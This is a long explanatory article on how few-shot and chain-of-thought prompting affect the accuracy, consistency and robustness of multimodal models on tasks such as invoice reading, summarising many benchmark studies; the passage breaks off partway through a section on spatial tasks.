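# Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting as ways to make deployed multimodal models more reliable

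## What are few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting, and what does reliability mean?

Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought prompting are two ways of writing an AI language model's input to improve its output. A few-shot prompt includes a few examples of inputs paired with the desired outputs. A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write intermediate steps before its answer, or includes examples that show such steps. Both methods date from 2020 to 2022, and researchers first tried them on models that handled only text. Developers have since applied them to multimodal models, which take images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. Many of these developers want consistency as much as capability, because a product that reads invoices or writes web pages has to work for every customer. Both methods also take little effort to try, because the developer only edits text and doesn't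 change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

### From photograph to answer

A prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including instructions, examples and images. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers. Images must be converted to a similar form. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Reasoning*, describe the usual design as three parts: an encoder for the image, a module that fuses image and text, and a language model that writes the answer.

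*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes a DeepMind model of the same name. Its encoder turns the picture into a grid of numerical features and flattens the grid into a sequence. A second network condenses that sequence, however long it is, into 64 visual tokens, and extra layers inside the language model draw on those tokens as it writes. In a design like this, the wording of the prompt matters only after the encoder has processed the picture. If the encoder has lost the difference between a 3 and an 8 in a blurred photograph, no instruction can recover it, though the model may still work out the digit from other numbers on the page.

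The older alternative is to convert the document to text and give the model only that. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on invoices and receipts, using eight models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. On scanned receipts, the best model extracted 87.46% of the fields correctly from the image, while no model exceeded 47.00% from the converted text.

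The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Picking at random according to those probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should give identical answers, but in practice they don't always. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it and still saw results vary. They point to the arithmetic on the server. Computers round numbers, the rounding depends on the order of the additions, and that order can shift with the load from other users. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which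 one is picked, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

### One task, four prompts

Take the task of reading the total from a photographed invoice. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) lists the parts of a typical prompt for such work: a role for the model, the instructions, the output format, perhaps one to five examples, and the document. A zero-shot prompt states the task and gives no worked examples:

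> Read the attached invoice. Reply with the total amount due and nothing else, as a number with two decimals.
> (photograph of the invoice)

A few-shot prompt puts solved cases in front of the new one:

> Read each invoice and give the total amount due.
> (photograph of invoice 1) Total: 121.00
> (photograph of invoice 2) Total: 1149.50
> (photograph of the new invoice) Total:

The examples settle points that the instruction leaves open, such as whether to write a currency sign and whether the total includes tax. Any change they cause in the model's behaviour is called in-context learning, which does not alter the model's weights.

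The simplest chain-of-thought prompt has no examples, only a request:

> Read the attached invoice and find the total amount due. Think step by step, then give the total on the last line as a number with two decimals.
> (photograph of the invoice)

A developer can also combine the two methods and write the reasoning into the examples:

> Read each invoice and give the total amount due.
> (photograph of invoice 1) The goods come to 100.00. Tax at 21% adds 21.00. The line "amount due" reads 121.00, which matches. Total: 121.00
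> (photograph of invoice 2) The goods come to 1000.00, less a discount of 50.00. Tax at 21% on 950.00 adds 199.50. The line "amount due" reads 1149.50, which matches. Total: 1149.50
> (photograph of the new invoice)

An experiment can therefore test examples and step-by-step reasoning separately. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) did this for code generation in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, testing 32 combinations of these two techniques and three other prompt features. When a study only uses the two techniques together, developers cannot tell which one caused the effect.

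### Where the methods came from

The term "shots", meaning examples in a prompt, goes back to GPT-3, a text-only OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. They also noted that an instruction alone can leave the task unclear. For instance, a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres doesn't specify which columns to include, but an example would show them.

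Flamingo extended the idea to images. Alayrac and colleagues built prompts from pairs of images and text, followed by a new image for the model to respond to. They trained the model on sequences of at most five images, but its performance kept improving with up to 32 examples. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose from 56.3% with no image examples to 63.1% with four and 67.6% with 32. TextVQA is closer to the invoice task because its answers depend on reading text in the image. Accuracy there was only 35.0%, 36.5% and 37.9% with the same numbers of examples. The baseline for both tests was Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompt, which contained two examples with the images removed. That is already a few-shot prompt by the definition used here, so these figures compare text-only examples with examples that include images.

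Chain-of-thought prompting began as a variant of few-shot prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight worked arithmetic problems with the reasoning between question and answer. To learn why this helped, they ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and measures the difference. Accuracy stayed near that of the ordinary few-shot prompt when the model printed a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and also when the reasoning came after the answer. The gain therefore depended on writing the steps in words before the answer, and neither extra length nor the mere presence of an explanation accounted for it. The method improved accuracy only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more, and on single-step problems the change was tiny or negative. It may therefore do little for the invoice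 task, or even reduce accuracy, since copying a clearly printed total is close to a single-step problem.

Later that year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and instead added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. They compared all four kinds of prompt on two sets of mathematical word problems, using OpenAI's text model text-davinci-002.

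| Prompt | MultiArith, % correct | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Few-shot, eight examples | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Few-shot, eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On these problems, the reasoning improved accuracy far more than the examples did. But on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. The model also wrote its reasoning as free text, so Kojima and colleagues had to send a second prompt to extract the answer in a usable form. Examples avoid this extra step because each one ends in the format the developer wants.

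Many current models don't need to be told to think step by step. These are reasoning models, which are trained to produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. Zhu and colleagues name OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among those that brought chain of thought into the model itself. An ordinary model writes out steps because of words in the prompt, and it tends to stop when the developer deletes them. Reasoning models learn to do this in training, and developers can often adjust how much they think before answering through a setting called reasoning effort. The usual advice has changed because telling such a model to think step by step asks for what it already does.

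### Four things called reliability

Engineers use "reliability" in a strict sense. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability means little until someone has specified what counts as a failure, the operating conditions under which the claim holds, and the evidence for it. Writing about prompts uses the term more loosely, and "more reliable" can refer to at least four different properties.

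The most common meaning of reliability is average accuracy, the share of test cases that the model gets right. Most prompt studies measure this. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, tested six prompting strategies on 2,400 Spanish electricity bills, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small. The best few-shot prompt, which included three examples with layouts different from those of the test bills, beat the zero-shot prompt by more than 19 points of F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missing values. Changing settings such as temperature had little effect. The result is encouraging for few-shot prompting, but both models are now old, and they received the bills as text, so it doesn't show whether few-shot prompting helps models read photographs. Pan and colleagues would say that average accuracy measures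 what a system is capable of, which is only part of what they mean by reliability.

Another property is getting the same result on repeated runs, which Rabanser and colleagues call consistency and distinguish from accuracy. If a model succeeds on a task with frequency p, they score its consistency as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two agent benchmarks (tests in which the model uses tools to complete a job). Overall reliability improved only a little over that period, while accuracy rose much more. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

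Valid output format matters whenever another program reads the answer. A person accepts "€1.149,50" as a total, but a program written to read 1149.50 may reject it or interpret it as a little over one euro. For this reason, Berghaus and colleagues counted any difference in commas and dots as an error. A correctly formatted reply may still contain the wrong number.

Reliability also includes robustness, which means steady behaviour on unusual inputs. In tests by Berghaus and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini scored 96.50% and 96.31% on clean synthetic invoices. On scanned receipts, some of them skewed or badly lit, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 87.46% and GPT-5 mini to 53.92%. Image quality may not explain the whole drop, because the receipts also required different fields. Still, a team that had tested only on clean invoices would have had almost no basis for choosing between the models.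 Rabanser and colleagues found that many models also lost accuracy when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, even though most of the same models handled tool failures well.

### The repeat-success rate

The repeat-success rate combines accuracy and consistency in one number. It is the share of tasks on which all k repeated attempts succeed or, for a single task, the chance that they all succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents under the name pass^k. In the paper, GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its repeat-success rate for eight attempts was below 25% in the retail part of the test. The similarly named pass@k, common in work on code, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

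If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, so its chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%. The result for a whole test set is the average of this probability across its tasks.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate the rate from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n:

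C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*AM-Bench* (2026) notes that with two successes in three runs and k = 3, the repeat-success rate is 0% while pass@3 is 100%. *Bank-World* (2026), which uses the same formula, adds that the estimate predicts new runs only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays fixed. A new model version or an edited prompt therefore requires new measurements.

The order of averaging and multiplying matters a lot. In an invented example, a team has 100 invoices and two prompts. Prompt A always reads the same 80 correctly and never the other 20. Prompt B reads each invoice correctly with probability 0.85, independently on every run.

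| Runs that must all succeed | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 80% | 61% |
| 5 | 80% | 44% |
| 8 | 80% | 27% |

Prompt B has the better average, so it would look better in a test with one run per invoice. But over five runs, Prompt A succeeds every time on 80% of the invoices, while Prompt B does so on about 44%.

Which prompt is better depends on what the team can do about errors. Prompt A fails on the same 20 invoices every time, so rerunning it won't fix them, but the team can look for what those invoices have in common and send similar ones to a person. Prompt B's errors fall on different invoices from run to run. If the errors are independent, the majority answer from five runs would be right about 97% of the time, at five times the cost. Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that it is correct, so *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test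 of medical reasoning, also reports agreement, which is the share of cases in which every attempt returns the same verdict, right or wrong. Subtracting the repeat-success rate from agreement gives the share of cases in which the model repeats the same mistake.

Real systems fall between the two prompts. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven recent models eight times on each of 45 audit tasks. The tasks involved files and spreadsheets, and the study did not compare prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69.17% of single attempts and passed all eight on 44.44% of the tasks. If every attempt had the same independent 69% chance of passing, the model would have passed all eight on about 5% of the tasks. It was thus much closer to prompt A, reliable on some tasks and unreliable on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 trailed it by about three points on single attempts (65.83%) and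 by about thirteen on passing all eight (31.11%).

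## What does a model that reads images learn from examples in its prompt?

Flamingo's accuracy on questions about photographs rose by 11 points when its prompt included 32 image examples, but that figure doesn't show what the model learned from them. An example can show the output format, such as a number with two decimals. It can show which answers are allowed, so that a model sorting photographs of parcels writes "damaged" or "intact" rather than "looks a bit torn". It can also show a rule that links image to answer, such as that a torn label counts as damage but a dented corner does not. A model can learn the format and the allowed answers from the text of the examples alone. To learn the rule, it has to compare the example images with their answers, and researchers disagree about how well models do that.

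*Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks that are well defined without examples from tasks that are not. Reading the total from an invoice is well defined, because the instruction and the invoice determine the answer. Assigning a company's private category codes to photographs is ill defined, because a new photograph doesn't show which code the company uses for it. If examples help with an ill-defined task, the model must have learned something from them. A gain on a well-defined task is harder to interpret, because the model could already attempt the task and may have learned only how to phrase its answer.

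### A rule that only the images reveal

Operator induction is an ill-defined task in miniature. Each image shows two numbers with a question mark between them, and the question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. A simplified prompt looks like this:

> (image: 2 ? 2) What is the result? Answer: 4
> (image: 3 ? 1) What is the result? Answer: 3
> (image: 4 ? 5) What is the result? Answer:

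Without the examples, 9, −1 and 20 are equally good answers, because the operation could be addition, subtraction or multiplication. The text of the examples shows only that the reply should be a bare number, so the model needs the images to identify the operation. The first example fits addition and multiplication but not subtraction, and the second fits only multiplication, so the answer is 20.

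In *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) included this task among seven that should be impossible to solve without the example images. They tested three small open models with no examples, with four examples with the images removed, and with four complete examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on operator induction.

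| Model | No examples | Four examples, text only | Four complete examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 13.7 | 18.7 | 67.3 |
| Idefics3 8B | 6.7 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 9.3 | 11.3 | 14.3 |

The text alone helped little, as intended. Qwen2-VL gained almost 49 points from the images, so it must have inferred the operator from them in many cases. The other two models hardly improved. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, went from 8% with no examples to 100% with four. On a harder task, multiplying the two numbers that a clock's hands pointed to, it went from 2% to 87%. Qwen2-VL stayed at 67% when Chen, Liu and colleagues gave it a fuller instruction to learn the operation on the numbers in each image.

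This ability doesn't show up on ordinary benchmarks. The same researchers tested Qwen2-VL on VQAv2, the photograph questions on which Flamingo had improved so much. It scored 78.6% with no examples, 78.7% with text-only examples and 79.1% with complete ones. The questions are well defined and the model could already answer most of them, so the examples could add little. A flat result on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn from example images.

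### The case that models copy the text

The simplest way to test whether a model uses the example images is to remove them. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) did this with seven open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, which wrote captions for photographs from the MS COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps benchmarks. For each photograph, the researchers retrieved the most similar pictures from the COCO training set and put them in the prompt with captions written by people. They then blacked out all the example pictures and ran the test again. Most of the models scored about the same, and both versions of the InstructBLIP model scored higher on Flickr30K and NoCaps with the pictures blacked out.

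Removing the pictures altogether had more varied effects. The LLaVA models and one version of InstructBLIP wrote better captions when the examples had captions but no pictures. The base version of Idefics2 got much worse, especially with few examples. Black rectangles had barely affected it, so it probably got worse because the prompt no longer alternated between images and text as its training data had.

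Dos Santos and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on each earlier token as it computes the next one. In the Idefics2 and LLaVA models, the largest weights fell on the opening words of the prompt, and much of the rest went to its end, where the new image and the instruction were. Blacking out the example pictures did not substantially change this pattern. One version of InstructBLIP, however, put most of its attention on images rather than the captions. Its scores kept falling as the number of examples grew, so heavy attention to images evidently doesn't ensure that a model uses them well.

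However, the design of this experiment favoured the text. A caption for a very similar photograph already describes much of the new one, so borrowing from it is a sensible shortcut. Captioning is also well defined without examples. The results show only that these models, none of which was large, did not need the example pictures. The models may still have been able to use them.

Huang and colleagues looked for shortcuts by changing where the examples came from. A model can copy the answer from an example that resembles the new question, or give whichever answer is most common among the examples. Both shortcuts work best when the examples come from the same dataset as the question. The researchers therefore also drew examples from a different dataset with the same kind of task, reasoning that a model that had learned how to answer questions about pictures should still benefit. OpenFlamingo,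 an open copy of Flamingo, improved steadily with more examples from the same dataset, but little or not at all with examples from the other one.

The scoring method partly explained this result. The test counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer, so a correct two-word answer failed if the reference was a single word. The model could learn the expected answer format from examples in the same dataset, but it could pick up the wrong format from examples taken from elsewhere.

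OpenFlamingo is an old model, so Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer ones, including Qwen2.5-VL with up to 72 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tested each model with one, two, four and eight examples, and compared the best of the four results with its result without examples. On TextVQA and OK-VQA, which score answers by matching text, some of the gains were large. Llama-3.2 11B rose from 53.9% to 74.6% on TextVQA, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answering directly, rose from 40.5% to 50.5% on OK-VQA. On three other datasets, a language model judged the answers, which makes wording matter less. Examples raised accuracy in only about a third of the 42 comparisons on these datasets, even though picking the best of four results favours the few-shot prompts. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 72B changed by less than half a percentage point on each of the three.

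The datasets differ in more than how they are marked, but the contrast fits the view that the examples mostly taught format. When the examples included worked reasoning, correcting it or filtering out the mistakes changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points in the two models tested, which also fits this view. Learning the format is still useful when a program reads the reply. In that case, a 20-point gain under exact matching improves the product, though it doesn't mean the model has got better at reading images.

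### Pictures that contradict expectations

The sceptical studies left open whether examples can ever improve how a model uses the new image in a well-defined task. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pictures for which format learning and visual learning should have different effects. A model shown a three-legged peacock will often report two legs, because birds nearly always have two. The researchers call such a learned expectation a training prior.

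Their main test set had 1,160 images and five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, giving the direction an object faces, and giving the position of one object relative to another. The correct answer was the expected one in 650 images and an unexpected one in the other 510, which showed things like a red tiger or a diamond-shaped stop sign. All the images came from or through Google's Gemini, so the two groups looked similar, and two people who did not know the intended answers had to agree on every image. The prompts held up to 32 examples from the same task, with equal numbers of each answer where possible.

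Examples helped more with the altered images than with the ordinary ones. If they taught only the format, they should have helped equally with both. With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on the altered images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 points on the altered images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Models with roughly 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved on the set as a whole, by 11.5 to 30.3 points.

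The ordinary images left room for improvement, since the 32-billion-parameter model started at 86.9% on them, but its score did not rise. A more serious concern than the ease of these images is that the examples, which mixed ordinary and altered pictures, simply taught the model to expect something odd. Control experiments help address this by giving Qwen3-VL 32B sixteen examples of various kinds before asking it to count animals' legs.

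| Content of the 16 examples | Leg counts correct, % |
|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1 |
| Animals, with the number of legs | 54.4 |
| Abstract shapes, with the number of shapes | 43.5 |
| Animals, with their colour | 34.6 |
| Traffic signs, with their shape | 25.2 |
| Number of legs, with blank images | 28.4 |

The gain disappeared entirely when the example images were blank, so neither the text of the examples nor the length of the prompt can explain it. Examples with abstract shapes produced about half of the full gain, even though they contained no strange animals. The model seems to have learned from these examples that it should count what is in the picture.

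Wang and colleagues describe this as a change in which of its abilities the model applies. In simplified form, with only two ways of answering:

P(correct) = P(counts) × P(correct if it counts) + P(recalls) × P(correct if it recalls)

Suppose a hypothetical model, without examples, counts an animal's legs in 20% of cases and otherwise recalls the usual number for the species. When it counts, it is correct 90% of the time. Recall always fails on a three-legged peacock, so accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. If examples raise the share of counting to 80%, accuracy rises to 72%. On an ordinary peacock, recall always succeeds, so the same change lowers accuracy from 98% to 92%. If the model counts correctly only 40% of the time, the examples raise accuracy on the three-legged peacock from 8% to only 32%.

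In the leg-counting task, 16 examples raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy by 32.6 points on altered images and lowered it by 7.0 points on ordinary ones. The gains shrank for animals with four or five legs, where counting is harder. The researchers also tested pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where there is no prior expectation to overcome. Examples did not reliably help there, and they lowered accuracy for some numbers, such as 10 and 15. A few examples can get a model to use an ability it already has, but they are a poor way to teach it a new one. A team whose invoices or parcels look typical also can't count on gains like those for the red tigers.

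Tests of the model's internal workings support this account. With 16 examples in the prompt, attention shifted away from the image tokens that the model represented as "peacock" and towards those it represented as legs. The researchers then blocked the "peacock" tokens without giving any examples, and accuracy at counting legs rose from 32.1% to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of other image tokens, chosen at random, lowered it to 28.2%.

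The older, sceptical results are compatible with these newer ones. Many of the sceptical results came from small models, and Wang and colleagues also found weaker and less selective gains in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues did test large models, but on questions where the model's expectations usually match the image. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the answers among 32 examples, so that most were wrong. Qwen3-VL 2B scored 63.4% with these examples and 63.7% without any, while the 235-billion-parameter version fell from 81.1% to 57.5%. The larger model followed the examples even when they were wrong, which makes mislabelled examples a bigger danger with capable models.

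### Why more examples can make things worse

Advice on prompting often warns against using too many examples, a problem called "over-prompting" or the "few-shot dilemma". The second name comes from *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), in which Tang, Tuncel and colleagues used models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma-3 and LLaMA-3.1 to classify written software requirements, a text-only task. Adding many relevant examples lowered performance in some of the models. The researchers gradually increased the number of examples to find the number that worked best for each model, and the resulting method beat the previous best by 1%. The finding is useful for tuning the number of examples, but it does not show a collapse in performance.

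The dramatic figures often cited with this warning come from elsewhere. In one, Gemma 7B drops from 77.9% to 39.9% when a prompt includes examples. Gemma 7B is not among the models that Tang and colleagues name. In a developer's blog post, *When More Examples Make Your LLM Worse*, Okuma attributes the figure to a study by Lin and Mohaisen at NDSS 2025, a security conference, on identifying types of vulnerability in code. Okuma does not give the number of examples or the prompt. The figure is second-hand and concerns an early text model, so it is little help in deciding how many images to put in a prompt today.

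In Okuma's tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% on a route-planning task with no examples, 64% with four and 33% again with eight, while four other models improved steadily. Scores on a classification task were round numbers such as 20%, 60% and 80%, which suggests that the tests were very small, so some of these swings may be noise. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a more systematic study of text classification, found four different patterns across five models, so there is no universal number at which examples start to do harm. Llama 3.3 70B's performance dropped sharply with a few examples and partly recovered with more, the reverse of Gemini's pattern.

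Among multimodal models, small ones show the clearest declines when examples are added. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 4B to count plain circles, it scored 95.0% without examples and 23.3% with sixteen. The 27-billion-parameter version stayed at about 95%. In captioning tests by dos Santos and colleagues, LLaVA v1.5's score dropped to zero with eight or more examples.

Such a decline can have several causes, the most obvious of which is training. LLaVA v1.5 was trained on single images, each paired with a text, so a prompt with eight pictures was unlike anything in its training data. The models that improved with more examples in that study had been trained on documents that mix many images with text. Later training can also reduce the benefit of examples. After its developers trained it to follow instructions, Idefics2 became better at captioning without examples, but with many examples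 it scored about 20 points lower on the study's caption measure than before.

Length is another cause. Image examples take up far more tokens than short text examples, and Wang and colleagues note that 16 or 32 of them can push a prompt above 100,000 tokens. Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICL-R* that the attention weights for each token sum to one, so a larger share for the examples leaves less for the new image and its question. This is worthwhile while the examples still add information. Once they have established the format and the rule, further examples mostly add tokens that draw attention away from the new image.

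Formatting errors may explain some of the declines. Wang and colleagues counted any reply without curly brackets around the answer as wrong, so a small model that omitted the brackets when given a long prompt would have scored zero even if it had counted correctly.

### Which examples, and in what order

Two prompts with the same number of examples can give very different results. Wang and colleagues drew ten different sets of examples for each task and number of examples. With 16 examples, Gemma-4 31B counted animals' legs correctly 76.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points between sets, some of which comes from random variation in the model's replies. Qwen3.5 4B averaged 58.2% when asked for the colour of a plain shape, but the standard deviation was 45 points, which means it did almost perfectly with some sets and failed almost completely with others. A team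 that gets a good result from the only set it tries may have been lucky.

The balance of answers in a set of examples is worth checking because a model may lean towards the most common answer. If seven of eight example photographs are labelled "intact", such a model will miss damaged parcels, and average accuracy may not reveal this if most parcels are intact. Wang and colleagues balanced the answers to keep this effect from distorting their results, so their study does not measure how much an unbalanced set worsens performance. A balanced set also needs at least one example of each possible answer, so four examples are too few when there are six possible answers.

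Order matters because models tend to give more weight to the end of a prompt. Dos Santos and colleagues therefore put the most similar example last in their captioning tests, and they cite earlier work in which models repeated the answers of the last examples even when earlier ones were more relevant. The size of the effect varies. In *Provoking Multi-modal Few-Shot LVLM via Exploration-Exploitation In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), reversing the examples changed the OK-VQA score by 0.3 points or less. But the method used only two examples, which have two possible orders, compared with 40,320 for eight examples.

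Choosing examples that resemble the new case helps more on some tasks than on others. In one task, Chen, Liu and colleagues asked models to name film characters to whom they had given invented names. When they chose the four examples by image similarity instead of at random, Qwen2-VL's score rose from 83.3% to 94.0%, and Phi-3.5-Vision's from 68.0% to 84.7%. A similar picture probably often showed the same character, which put the answer in the prompt. On operator induction, where the model needs a rule and can't just look up a name, the same method added less than 1.5 points for each of the three open models.

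Qiu and colleagues describe how an example with a similar question can lead a model to repeat that example's answer even when the new image calls for a different one. An example invoice from the same supplier shows the model where to find the total, but it also puts a plausible wrong total in the prompt. In the electricity-bill study by Gómez and Sánchez, the best prompt used bills with different layouts from those in the test, so examples don't have to closely resemble the new document.

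### Choosing examples for each new input

A fixed set of examples has to serve every input. Alternatively, software can pick a few examples for each input from a pool of solved cases. The usual method converts every image or question into a list of numbers and retrieves the cases whose numbers are closest to the new input's. Older methods such as BM25 compare the words of the questions. Chen, Zhai and colleagues used Qwen-VL, a model from 2023, to compare these methods with one that learns which examples to pick. The scores are from four sets of questions about images, and the last column covers only the mathematics questions in a set called MMStar.

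| Choice of examples | OK-VQA | TextVQA | VizWiz | MMStar, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 57.5 | 65.2 | 32.8 | 33.2 |
| Random | 61.1 | 67.4 | 40.5 | 28.8 |
| Most similar | 60.6 | 67.2 | 48.7 | 27.1 |
| BM25 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 43.6 | 24.9 |
| Learned selection | 64.7 | 67.4 | 53.6 | 29.3 |

Picking the most similar examples worked no better than picking at random on OK-VQA and TextVQA, but much better on VizWiz, which consists of photographs and questions from blind people. On the mathematics questions, every kind of example lowered the score. The researchers argue that a related example misleads the model because a small difference between two problems can require a completely different solution. Examples also lowered the score on MMStar's questions about fine visual detail, from 37.6 to between 31.4 and 36.2 depending on the method. This agrees with the finding that examples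 do little to improve weak perception.

The learned method works by trial and error. A small network receives the new question and the pool, and picks examples one at a time, taking into account those it has already picked. During training, it picks several combinations for each question, and Qwen-VL answers the question with each one. The network then becomes more likely to pick the combinations that led to correct answers. When the network had to pick each example independently, the score on OK-VQA fell by 1.4 points, so the combination matters as well as the individual examples. The trained network tended to pick a dissimilar example first and a similar one second.

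Performance with learned selection also rose and then fell as the number of examples grew, and the researchers settled on two. They suspect that larger sets made the selection network harder to train. If so, the peak reflects the selection method more than any limit of Qwen-VL. Averaged over all the tests, learned selection scored 45.9, against 44.3 for similarity, 42.5 for random choice and 41.0 for no examples. To gain 1.6 points over similarity, a team would need a large pool of solved cases and would have to train a separate network. Similarity search needs only the pool, but the prompt then differs for every input, which makes faults harder to reproduce.

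Selection can also make results worse. When Okuma replaced hand-picked examples with ones chosen by word overlap, GPT-OSS 120B fell to 35% on the route-planning task with two examples, while the hand-picked set kept it above 50%. This test was again small and text-only, but it is a reason to compare any selection method with a fixed set.

Some methods use training to get more benefit from examples or to avoid including them in every prompt. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained around 150 numbers that adjust how much attention Qwen2-VL pays to each image in the prompt. The model's average score over their seven tasks rose from 77.7% with ordinary examples to 83.0%, but it still needs the examples in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues run a model with examples, then train small added modules so that a copy without examples computes nearly the same thing. This takes close to the same computation as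 a zero-shot prompt. They tested it on two open models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a commercial model through its public interface can only edit the prompt.

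## When does step-by-step reasoning help with images, and when does it hurt?

Worked examples can get a model to count a peacock's legs instead of recalling the usual number. Asking it to reason step by step might seem a simpler way to get the same care, but with images the results depend heavily on the task. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, compared direct answers with step-by-step answers on twelve tasks, six of them perception tasks and six that call for more reasoning. For 14 non-reasoning models, they report these average changes:

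| Task | What the model has to do | Change with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve a problem that includes a figure | +6.1% |
| Multi-image questions | Compare several pictures | +4.9% |
| Science | Answer from charts, tables and diagrams | +2.9% |
| Knowledge questions | Combine the picture with outside facts | −3.3% |
| Visual grounding | Give the coordinates of a box around a described object | −4.6% |
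| Object counting | Count the objects in a picture | −4.8% |

These are probably percentage points, because the researchers plot them as gains over direct answers, but they write "%" throughout and publish no table of the underlying scores. The samples were also small. The counting task had 200 questions, so a drop of 4.8 points for one model is about ten answers. Each model had only one attempt, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers fairly random. An average over many models is steadier than a single model's result, though all the models answered the same 200 questions.

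One of the geometry questions shows why step-by-step reasoning helps with mathematics. Four angles on a straight line measure x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, and the question asks for x. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose 168 when it answered directly. When it wrote out the steps, it set the sum of the angles to 180 degrees and got the correct answer, 144. The figure was easy to read, and the hard part was the algebra. In counting questions, the hard part is reading the image. The 7-billion-parameter version was asked how many items were in a computer-generated scene of cars, bicycles and scooters. It listed seven of them one by one and answered seven, but there were nine. Listing objects carefully doesn't help the model count the ones it has missed.

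On puzzles that rely on logic or algorithms, writing out the steps often helped larger models and often hurt smaller ones. A single job can also involve both perception and reasoning. Copying the printed total from an invoice is perception, but checking it against the line items takes arithmetic, so a developer might ask for written steps only for the check.

The 14 models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral Small 3.1 and nine open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models now exist. Jin and colleagues also tested eight reasoning models of the same generation. The open ones improved only slightly on the models they were built from, perhaps because their training focused on mathematics. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a commercial model, improved on many kinds of reasoning task, with a 24.7% gain on algorithmic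 puzzles.

### Losses on spatial questions

Psychologists had already found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thinking into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested models on tasks of this kind. In one, a model saw a face and had to find the same person among several other photographs. Describing a face can make people worse at recognising it, and step-by-step prompts also lowered the accuracy of the vision models tested.

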